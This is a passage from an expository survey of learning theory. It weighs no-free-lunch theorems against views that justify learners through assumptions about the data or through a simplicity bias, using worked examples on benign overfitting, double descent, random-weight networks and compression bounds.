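Gastpar and colleagues accept that validation works but distinguish it from a bound. Validation measures the loss after training and gives little insight into why the learner succeeded. A good bound would predict how learners behave in a wide range of conditions and help people design new learners. The theorems therefore limit explanation more than practical assurance, since anyone can still test whether an image classifier works on images from the same source as its training data.

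They also acknowledge that uniform tightness may be the wrong goal. A bound that is tight for the networks and data people use is valuable even if it is loose for others, and one can check its tightness in a given case by measuring the loss. But the check uses a validation set, which already gives the loss without the bound. The bound would add an explanation of the low loss, which has to include whatever distinguishes the cases where the bound is tight from those where it isn't.

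Another objection is that natural data may fall outside the theorems. The parity estimator fails because the true parity could be either favoured or unfavoured. If it were favoured 99 times in 100, an estimate of 0 on the ambiguous samples would be right 99% of the time. Gastpar and colleagues reply by pointing to the special architectures that can learn some parities. This shows that the theorem applies to those networks if the unfavoured parities can also occur, but not that anything like those parities occurs in photographs or text.

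If some learner is accurate on all the distributions that can occur, we can also tell how well every other learner is doing, as Gastpar and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. For example, once 20 examples have identified the true parity on ten bits, we can calculate the loss of any other learner's hypothesis by comparing it with that parity. So a tight bound can be missing only when no single learner is accurate on all the possible distributions.

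Gastpar and colleagues propose stating each bound with either a set of natural distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or assumptions implying that the learner can't learn any favoured part of the kind the theorem requires. They suggest that future work focus on particular combinations of learner and distribution. Some existing information-theoretic bounds already depend on both and can be tight, but they think these bounds don't reveal which properties of the combination made learning succeed, so the bounds are about as informative as a validation set. They also stress that how far their theorems apply to existing bounds is debatable, and encourage readers to form their own opinion.

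If the true parity uses only the first five bits, as the parity learner assumes, then 0 is the correct error estimate whenever exactly one favoured parity fits the sample. But such a sample can't support that assumption, because an unfavoured parity would have produced the same labels just as often. Support would have to come from further examples or from prior knowledge of where the data came from.

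## The view that a learner is justified only by assumptions about its data

If a sample can't show that a learner's bias is right, the bias has to rest on an assumption about the source of the data. One response to the no-free-lunch theorems is to accept this fully. On this view, a learner does well only when its bias matches that source, no bias is good in itself, and users should state the match as an assumption.

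### Bias as an assumption

The view is older than the theorems. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Riddle (1999) concludes in course notes that a learner with no prior assumptions about the target has no rational basis for labelling any unseen input.

The bowls of oats in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrate this. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and fresh or reeking, which makes eight possible bowls. Suppose a hot, bright, fresh bowl and a cold, dull, fresh bowl are tasty, and a hot, bright, reeking one is not. Of all the ways to label the eight bowls as tasty or not, 32 fit these examples, and each of the other five bowls is tasty in exactly half of those 32.

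Now suppose that a bowl is tasty exactly when it meets every requirement on some list, such as "hot and fresh". Candidate elimination, a classic learner, makes this kind of assumption. The two tasty bowls differ in temperature and colour, so the list can't include either. The reeking bowl isn't tasty, so the list isn't empty. The only list left is "fresh", so the three examples determine all eight labels. But if fresh bowls are tasty only when they are hot and bright or cold and dull, the sample is the same and the learner is wrong about the other two fresh bowls.

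Wolpert draws a stronger conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct it from several papers, he holds that users have no formal justification for using a learner unless they can show that the real distribution of targets suits it. He says that some learners do better than others in practice because real targets are not uniformly distributed, but his claim is about what we can prove without assumptions. He also argues that the uniform distribution is not an unusual case, because as many distributions over targets favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A.

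Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every learner needs a bias but deny that all learners are equally justified. Counting distributions over targets raises the same problem again, since we can ask why each of those distributions should count equally. They also agree with Rao and colleagues that learning is impossible if targets are uniformly distributed. Suppose inputs have 40 yes-or-no attributes, all combinations are equally likely, and the sample has a million examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's results imply that for any class of 1,000 hypotheses, the best and the worst both have an expected loss within 0.002 of one half. They conclude that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution and has not done so.

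### Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker claim that any learner that takes only data does badly on some distribution where another learner does well. But they point out that many standard methods take two inputs, a sample and a hypothesis class. Empirical risk minimisation, which returns the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, doesn't define a learner without a class. Bayesian methods likewise need a prior. The theorem applies to the method combined with a particular class, but the method can still have a guarantee that holds for every class.

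For a class of N hypotheses and n examples, on any distribution, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ lowest loss in the class + √(ln N / 2n).

With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.019. The same proof shows that the opposite method, which returns the hypothesis with the highest training loss, has an expected loss within 0.019 of the worst in the class. If losses in the class range from 0.05 to 0.95, minimising training loss gives an expected loss of at most 0.07, and maximising it gives at least 0.93.

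Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation, which trains several learners on half the sample and picks the one that does best on the other half. Wolpert had rated this method equal to its opposite, which picks the one that does worst. With 100 learners and 10,000 examples, the expected loss of cross-validation is at most 0.022 above that of the best learner trained on the same half. The expected loss of the opposite method is at most 0.022 below that of the worst.

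These guarantees are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If empirical risk minimisation does much worse than another learner, its hypothesis class lacks a hypothesis as good as the one the other learner found. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the justification for the method model-relative, meaning that if we have reason to believe the class contains a good hypothesis, we also have reason to believe the method will find one nearly as good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) contrasts this with an absolute justification, which would show that a class works well whatever the data, and which no class can have.

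Empirical risk minimisation assumes that hypotheses that did well in the past will do well in future, and one could object that this is itself a bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the problem already includes this assumption, because it stipulates that past and future examples come from the same distribution. Given that stipulation, this bias is provably good and the opposite bias is provably bad.

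Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A shopper choosing mangoes only has to assume something about mangoes. That assumption needs support too, presumably from an earlier induction with assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this regress, but say it soon reaches assumptions that nobody arrived at by machine learning, and from there it is the old problem of induction.

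The account fits deep learning less well, as its proponents acknowledge. A large network can express almost any function, so choosing its architecture hardly amounts to stating an assumption about the data. Much of the bias comes from stochastic gradient descent, which reaches only some of the many parameter settings with zero training loss. The learner is therefore hard to separate from its bias, and we have no clearly stated class of functions relative to which we could justify the result.

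### Simple classes and simple hypotheses

Researchers often supply the missing assumption by saying that networks are biased toward simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that "simple" has two meanings here and that a theorem supports only one of them.

In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a hypothesis class, and a low VC dimension guarantees that the training loss is close to the population loss. This is a reason to use a small class even for someone who doesn't believe the world is simple. The class may contain no good hypothesis, but then the training loss will be high and the user will notice. A learner that can fit anything can have a low training loss even when its population loss is high, and Gastpar and colleagues proved that sometimes nothing else computed from the sample can reveal this.

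Newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual hypotheses. Mikhail Belkin proposes that successful learners choose the smoothest function that fits the data, and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposes that networks favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts identify a preference, label it simplicity, and then assume that it is a good one. The label brings to mind Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, which makes a substantive assumption look like a principle everyone already accepts.

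A class of hypotheses can be simple even if its members are complex. For example, 100 random labellings of a million images form a small class, though each labelling takes about a million bits to describe. With 10,000 examples, the training losses of all 100 are within 0.021 of their population losses at least 95% of the time. This guarantee depends on the number of hypotheses, so it would be the same for 100 hypotheses with very short descriptions.

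Goldblum and colleagues' bound seems to be a counterexample, since it gives a smaller penalty to a hypothesis with a shorter program. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this kind depend on a prior, and are tight only if that prior gives high weight to hypotheses that fit the data. The reply is mostly right. The same bound holds for any weights we fix in advance, so it gives no reason to expect that short hypotheses will fit. When a short hypothesis does fit, the bound is a real guarantee for it, but the bound doesn't explain why this happens so often.

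### Dependence on the encoding

Like Ebtekar and colleagues, Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the language used to describe it. For example, if a programming language has the list of 100 random labellings built in, we can specify each of them in seven bits instead of a million.

Counting parameters has the same problem. To see how the one-parameter classifiers based on the sign of sin(ωx) can produce any labels, take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose we want the labels minus, plus and minus. Setting ω = 1,011π works:

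| x | ωx | Same angle, less full turns | Sign of the sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | 1.1π | minus |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 0.11π | plus |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1.011π | minus |

The first three digits of 1,011 encode the labels of the third, second and first points, in that order, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. The last digit is always 1. Encoding the labels of 50 points in the same way takes a number with 51 digits. A single parameter can therefore store as many labels as we like, and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a parameter count is only one of many ways to describe a class.

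The norm of the weights, a common measure of simplicity, also depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose a mango has colour 1, softness 1 and a quality score of 1. The smallest weights that reproduce the score are ½ and ½, so colour and softness each contribute half. If we instead measure softness on a scale from 0 to 10, the mango's softness is 10, and with the smallest weights it contributes 99% of the score. For this reason, Sterkenburg and colleagues count the choice of language as part of the bias.

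### Where the assumption could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simple hypotheses, without endorsing any. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and treats this as a basic principle of induction that we can't ultimately justify. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general principle hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that this success is what we wanted to explain. That objection is weaker than it looks, because evidence often supports the hypothesis that explains it. A more serious problem is that simplicity depends on language, so a simple world would help only if it were simple in terms that suit the learner.

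Alternatively, people may make their data simple by the way they collect, classify and standardise it. CIFAR10, for example, contains only small images of one size, sorted into ten familiar classes. This explanation is less plausible for internet text, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, people do little more than gather.

A more modest approach is to look for assumptions that hold in one domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that the images on which networks succeed have special statistical properties, such as patterns that follow power laws across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in the same year that a simplicity bias isn't useful everywhere. In their account, networks with the standard activation function are nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data. Sterkenburg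 and colleagues call this approach something of a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with separate investigations of each domain. But if a learner succeeds only by matching its data, we should expect to need those separate investigations.

### Double descent

Interpolating noisy data is a good test of this view, because in linear regression we can work out when it does harm. Classical advice is to avoid a perfect fit, since a learner that fits the noise in its sample should predict badly. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a different pattern, double descent, in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models. As the hypothesis class grows, test error falls, then rises until the learner can only just fit its sample perfectly, and then falls again.

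*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) illustrates this with least squares, where the number of examples is fixed and the number of input dimensions grows. If several weight vectors fit perfectly, the learner takes the one with the smallest norm. With 100 examples and independent, standard normal inputs, we can calculate how much the label noise adds to the squared error on new data:

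| Input dimensions | Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 110 dimensions, there are few ways to fit the sample perfectly, and even the smallest weights that do so are large. Increasing the number of dimensions to 1,000 allows many more perfect fits, including some with much smaller weights.

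More dimensions don't always help, however. With 1,000 dimensions, the noise does little damage, but the learner recovers on average only a tenth of the true weights, because 100 examples give no information about most directions. Alicia Curth and colleagues have also questioned double descent itself. They argue that for several of these methods the usual U-shaped curve returns if we count the effective number of parameters, though they don't address deep learning.

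### When fitting noise does no harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) give conditions under which a perfect fit is harmless, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They assume that the label is a linear function of the input plus noise, and compare the minimum-norm interpolator with the best linear rule. The result depends mainly on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions. For each k, they define two "effective ranks":

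r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both measure how many directions are left after the first k, giving less weight to those with little variance. If m directions are left and all have the same variance, both equal m.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. With noise of variance σ², the noise then adds an error of order

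σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the error from estimating weights in the k* strongest directions. The second is the error from fitting the noise using all the other directions, which is small if there are many of them. The learner loses little of the signal if r₀/n is small. Bartlett and colleagues call a covariance benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero as the sample grows.

Suppose there are 100 examples, one direction with variance 1, and 10,000 weak directions with variance 1/10,000 each. Then r₀ = 2, k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. They tend to zero if the number of weak directions grows as the square of the sample size while their total variance stays at 1. The noise does little harm because the weak parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular. The learner can correct its prediction for one training example using that example's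 weak part, which barely affects its predictions elsewhere. By direct calculation, the added error is about 2% of the noise variance.

Now suppose the variances are λ_k = 1/k². Then r_k is roughly k, so k* grows in proportion to n and k*/n doesn't tend to zero. The formula of Simon and colleagues gives a total error from noise of about twice the noise variance, however large the sample. The best linear rule would have half that error.

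The boundary between the two cases is narrow when the number of dimensions is infinite and the covariance stays fixed. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1) are benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. For α = 1 and β = 2, the damage from noise shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln n, where n is the sample size, so squaring n roughly halves the damage. They consider benign overfitting more typical of spaces with a large but finite number of dimensions. They say their theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, even very wide ones, because it requires inputs built from independent components. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, overfitting in practice is often between benign and harmful, though closer to benign.

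A suitable covariance isn't enough if the true relationship isn't linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) gives an example. The first coordinate x₁ is uniform, say between −1 and 1, and the label is e^(x₁). The other coordinates are random, with a total squared length about equal to the label, and there are enough of them for the learner to fit any sample. The best linear rule gives x₁ a weight of 1.10 and has a squared error of 1.41. The minimum-norm interpolator gives x₁ a weight close to zero and has an error of 1.81, the same as always predicting 0. It effectively divides the importance of each example by the squared length of its other coordinates, which cancels the label.

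Shamir also proves that benign overfitting on one regression problem can rule it out on another. A learner that fits every label exactly has zero training loss under both squared error and absolute error. But predicting the mean of the possible labels minimises expected squared error, while predicting the median minimises expected absolute error. If the noise is skewed, the mean and median differ, and the same interpolator can't be close to the best for both.

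Classification tolerates larger errors, because a prediction only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. Shamir considers a similar high-dimensional setting in which a linear rule would separate the classes perfectly if there were no label noise. He shows that overfitting is then benign for some positive amount of label noise under almost any distribution of the main coordinates.

In all these regression examples, the learner follows the same rule and fits its sample perfectly, so whether it predicts well depends on the distribution. Someone with plenty of unlabelled inputs could check the covariance, but they couldn't check the assumption that the relationship is linear, because that assumption concerns the labels.

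### The main objection

Critics can say that this view gives us no way to choose which assumption to make. We can explain any success afterwards by saying that the learner's bias matched the data, and any failure by saying that it didn't. Someone about to train a network on a new kind of data learns only that the network will work if its bias is suitable.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that a general method can't supply the assumption, and that we can ask no more of such a method than a model-relative justification. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the particular problem. Stating the assumption is still useful because others can then test it. In Shamir's example, a user who had written down "the label is a linear function of the input" could plot the labels against x₁ and see that they follow a curve.

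They concede that this doesn't fully explain why induction succeeds. Wolpert had already called it a profound paradox that we infer so well in practice, given the theorems and how little we know beforehand. The reply is most convincing when someone chose a hypothesis class for a reason, and less so for neural networks, whose users rarely have an assumption to state. Work like Batterman and Woodward's could supply an assumption for images, and other researchers might find others for text or sound. But if one kind of network does well in many unrelated domains, a separate assumption for each doesn't explain why the same bias suits them all.

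## The view that real data share a simplicity that one learner can exploit

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are compressible and that neural networks favour compressible labellings, and that this one bias explains their success across unrelated domains. They accept that the no-free-lunch theorems are mathematically correct, but think they should play no part in deciding which learners to build, because the theorems give most of their weight to data that people almost never encounter.

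### Compressible inputs and labels

If every string of n bits is equally likely, almost every string is incompressible. The chance that some program at least k bits shorter than the string can output it is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for k = 21. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under the uniform distribution, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, though anyone would bet on 1.

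The standard compression program bzip2 shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, including the program needed to decompress them. Random data of the same original size would have an astronomically small chance of shrinking that far. Shuffling the data first more than doubled the compressed size of the reviews, to 836.7 MB, but raised that of the recordings only to 9.69 GB. The order of the data therefore matters a great deal in the text and less in the speech.

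A classifier predicts labels, so it matters more whether the labels can be compressed once we know the inputs. A trained network can compress them. With arithmetic coding, a label to which the network gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so a label predicted confidently and correctly takes almost no space. But we also have to store the network. The small Inception that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 has about 1.6 million weights, or 53 million bits at 32 bits each, while the 50,000 labels take only 166,000 bits without any compression.

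Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained networks whose weights could change only along a few thousand randomly chosen directions, and stored one rounded number for each direction. The code for the architecture and the decompressor took about 2.5 KB, or 20,000 bits. Suppose the rounded numbers take another 20,000 bits and the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.7. The labels then take about 26,000 bits, for a total of 66,000 instead of 166,000.

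They applied this method to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) using convolutional networks, and to tabular datasets from the public repository OpenML using small fully connected networks. They first balanced the classes in the tabular datasets, since labels that are nearly all the same are trivially compressible. The method compressed the labels of both image datasets and most tabular datasets well below the size of a direct encoding. These labellings are therefore not typical of those in the uniform average. This nearly restates that networks predict the labels well, but it adds that fairly small networks are enough.

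### A limit on fitting random labels

Goldblum and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose each of n inputs has a random label from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

CE(p) is the cross-entropy of the classifier p, the average over the dataset of −ln of the probability that p gives to the correct label. K(p) is the length in bits of the shortest program for p, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. A classifier that gives all C classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln C, so the theorem limits how far any classifier can improve on guessing.

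The proof relies on there being fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ programs of at most m bits, but Cⁿ possible labellings. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random labelling therefore needs a program of more than n log₂ C − log₂(1/δ) − 3 bits. But the labels can also be described by any classifier's program followed by an arithmetic code of about n × CE(p)/ln 2 bits. This description can't be shorter than the shortest one, so a short classifier must have a high cross-entropy on those labels.

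With ten classes, guessing uniformly gives a cross-entropy of 2.303. If we ignore c, the theorem gives a 20,000-bit classifier with δ = 0.01 a minimum of about 2.02 on 50,000 random labels and 2.29 on a million. For the small Inception, which has 53 million bits, the bound on 50,000 labels is far below zero, so it rules nothing out. This is consistent with the network memorising those labels.

Wolpert's theorem concerns unseen labels, whereas this theorem is about labels that the classifier may already have seen, but it still has a consequence for new data. Given the images, we can rebuild a memorising network from its training program and its 50,000 training labels, which together take about 186,000 bits. The network's cross-entropy is therefore at least 2.29 on ten million randomly labelled images, including the 50,000 it memorised, however many weights it has.

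### Image networks applied to tables

Compressible data help a learner only if the learner favours the right compressible labellings. To test whether one architecture's preference carries over to other domains, Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data into images. The tables came from problems such as predicting advertisement clicks and airline delays. Each feature became one pixel of a greyscale image, with zeros filling any remaining space. They then trained a small nine-layer convolutional network to predict the labels from the images.

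Convolutional networks are severely mismatched to tabular data. They assume that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, but neighbouring columns of a table may have nothing in common. The networks still predicted well on new rows. Goldblum and colleagues also calculated generalisation bounds from the compressed size of each network, using the prior-weighted bound with higher weights for shorter programs. The bounds were close to the measured test errors, and the researchers conclude that a preference for low complexity almost entirely explains the networks' success.

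That conclusion is too strong because, as Zhang and Louis found, most of such a bound can come from the compressed network's training error rather than its complexity. The experiment does show that convolutional networks can provide short descriptions of labels unrelated to images. This is evidence of shared structure, although a network can beat chance on tabular data and still do worse than methods designed for such data.

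### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues measured the preference for simplicity directly in language models. They built number sequences from formulas containing addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. They then recorded the probability that several sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to each sequence. They cut all sequences to 30 digits so that longer numbers didn't distort the comparison.

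The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell roughly exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Davinci, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller Ada did. But GPT-3 had trained on a vast amount of text, which no doubt contains many simple number sequences, so the preference could have come from that text.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore repeated the test with untrained models. They gave GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, a million sets of random weights and generated one ten-bit string from each. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained models also generated low-complexity strings far more often than high-complexity strings. They predicted the next bit better than chance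 on simple strings, though their average accuracy over all 1,024 strings was necessarily one half.

With longer strings, the untrained preference almost disappears. The table gives the average complexity of 100,000 strings of 100 bits from each source. Uniformly random strings have an average complexity slightly below 100 because their last few bits often match their first few by chance.

| Source | Untrained | Trained |
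|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Uniformly random bits | 98.36 | – |

The gap between 98.36 and 98.00 is statistically beyond doubt with so many samples, but it is tiny. Training lowers the average by another 37 to 52. At this length, nearly all of the preference for repetition comes from the data rather than the untrained architecture. These results are weak evidence that language models start out with a strong bias towards simplicity.

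### Why random weights favour simple functions

The evidence from classifiers is stronger. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

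The probability of a function was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common function was about half as likely as the most common. The formula that fits the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, whereas if all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and none would be likely to appear twice. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

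To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and used a Lempel-Ziv measure. This measure is low for strings with repeated patterns, which a file-compression program can shrink. All the common functions had low complexity. The team found a similar correlation for a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR10.

A theorem about computable maps explains why common functions, meaning those that random networks often compute, must be simple. At most 100 functions can each have a probability of 1% or more. If the procedure for drawing random networks is easy to describe, we can specify one of these functions by describing the procedure and giving the function's position among the 100, which takes seven more bits. A common function therefore has a short description. But this argument doesn't prove that any functions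 are common.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) shows why random weights produce some functions more often than others. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one if the output weights of its spare units are zero. The input weights of those units can then take any value without changing the output, so a very large number of weight settings produce the same function.

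Suppose a narrow network with ten inputs and three hidden units labels the data correctly, and we draw the weights of a network with 100 hidden units at random. Each weight has four possible values, including zero, and the units have no bias terms. The wide network copies the narrow one if three of its hidden units have the right input weights, which fixes 30 weights, and all 100 output weights have particular values. The other 970 weights don't matter. The probability of a copy is therefore at least 4⁻¹³⁰, whereas any one setting of all 1,100 weights has a probability of 4⁻¹¹⁰⁰.

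This tiny probability is enough for a useful guarantee. Consider a learner that keeps drawing random weights until a network fits the sample. If p is the probability of drawing a copy of the correct function, the learner needs about 1/p draws at most. It is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p hypotheses that was fixed before it saw the sample, and the required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ for any sample larger than

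(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

In the example, reaching a loss below 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 1,900 training examples. A guarantee based on all 1,100 weights would require about 15,300. Doubling the network's width raises these numbers to about 3,300 and 30,500.

The theorem assumes that a narrow network can label the data without error, so it doesn't show that real data are simple. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that for a version of their bound to match the test error of ResNet18, a standard image network, on ImageNet, the narrow network would need to have an eighth of ResNet18's channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether a network that small can label ImageNet correctly, and standard training might not find it even if it exists. Drawing random weights until the network fits the training data is impractical beyond a few dozen examples, although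 in small experiments the resulting networks predicted about as well as ordinarily trained ones.

### Weakening the bias

These studies leave open whether the simplicity bias causes good predictions or merely accompanies some other useful property. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the bias. They used networks with the same seven yes-or-no inputs, but with ten layers and a tanh activation function. When the initial weights have a large spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and random networks produce more complex functions.

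The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested on the other 64. For simple targets, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer test errors than those with a standard deviation of 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the sample did no better than chance.

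The networks with the weaker bias still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this preference was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. With the standard bias, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 512 times as likely as those of complexity 10.

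Changing the initial weights could also have affected training in other ways. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using any trained networks. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits all 64 examples in about one in 850 such sets. They multiplied these probabilities by how often untrained networks produce functions of each complexity. The resulting prediction captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs for both strengths of bias, so the bias itself probably caused most of the difference.

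Larger networks behaved similarly on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A larger spread of initial weights, or more layers, made random networks more complex and raised the test error. On MNIST, the advantage of a stronger bias toward simplicity shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels. They couldn't calculate predictions for these larger networks, so this evidence is only correlational. They also couldn't make the bias much stronger than usual, so they couldn't test whether too much simplicity would do harm too, as they expected.

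### A flexible class with a soft preference

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) draws on these findings to recommend building learners with a hypothesis class large enough to fit anything and a soft preference for some of its hypotheses, instead of restricting the class to avoid overfitting.

Wilson's main example is a high-degree polynomial with a larger penalty on higher powers of x. If wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, the learner minimises its error on the sample plus the sum of γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. Suppose the sample consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the degree is 15, and the learner must fit both points exactly. With γ = 1, all the powers have the same penalty, so the learner gives each power from x to x¹⁵ a coefficient of 1/15. It then predicts 0.07 at x = ½ and about 4,369 at x = 2. With γ = 10, it returns approximately 0.9x + 0.09x²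 + 0.009x³ + …, and predicts 0.47 and 2.25 at the same values of x. Between the two sample points, this curve is close to the straight line that Wilson describes.

The same polynomial can fit complicated data if the sample requires it. In Wilson's experiments, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as an ordinary polynomial of degree 2 or 15 on three targets at every sample size. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 could fit pure noise perfectly while giving reasonable fits to structured data. Wilson concludes that the random-label results of Zhang and colleagues are not peculiar to neural networks and require no new theory, because the prior-weighted bound already distinguishes a short hypothesis from a long one in the same class.

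Mingard and colleagues directly compared restricting a learner to simple functions with giving it a preference for them. They let learners return only functions up to a maximum complexity, then raised the maximum. The error of the learner with no preference rose steadily once the maximum exceeded the target's complexity. The error of the network with the standard bias hardly changed, because it rarely returned the more complex functions even when they were allowed.

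Goldblum and colleagues tried a similar idea on image networks. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, does well on small datasets, while larger transformers (networks with fewer built-in assumptions about images) do better on ImageNet. They trained both kinds and mixed their outputs, penalising the larger network's share of the mixture. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
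|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet with ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet with Swin-B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

Most of the mixtures nearly match the better of their two networks, but on CIFAR-100 the mixture with ViT-B/16 does 3.2 points worse than GoogLeNet alone. The experiment also mixes two networks that are already trained, so it is closer to choosing between learners than to training one flexible learner with a soft preference.

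Wilson also argues that adding parameters can strengthen the preference for simplicity, because large networks often compress to a smaller size after training than small ones do. One proposed reason is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well and tolerate small changes make up a larger share in larger networks. Wilson calls the full explanation an open question. Results on random networks suggest that size matters less. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the probabilities of functions to change little once a network can express them all, and the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues weakens slowly as width increases. These results are compatible with Wilson's argument if the extra compressibility of large networks arises during training.

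### Choosing among millions of learners

Even if no single learner suits every problem, people could try many and keep the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate how much overfitting this causes. Suppose someone picks the best of 100 million trained models by testing them all on 20,000 validation examples. Giving each model a weight of 10⁻⁸ in the prior-weighted bound limits the gap between validation error and true error to

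√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points, with 99% probability. Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4 points. Squaring the number of models, to 10¹⁶, raises the gap only from 2.4 to 3.2 points.

They extend the argument to every model that a short program can describe, and mention a nearly state-of-the-art image model whose code fits in 280 characters. They expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough to choose among all programs of that length. But under their own bound, a program of 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, could have a gap as large as 20 points with 20,000 validation examples. Limiting the gap to five points would take about 310,000 examples.

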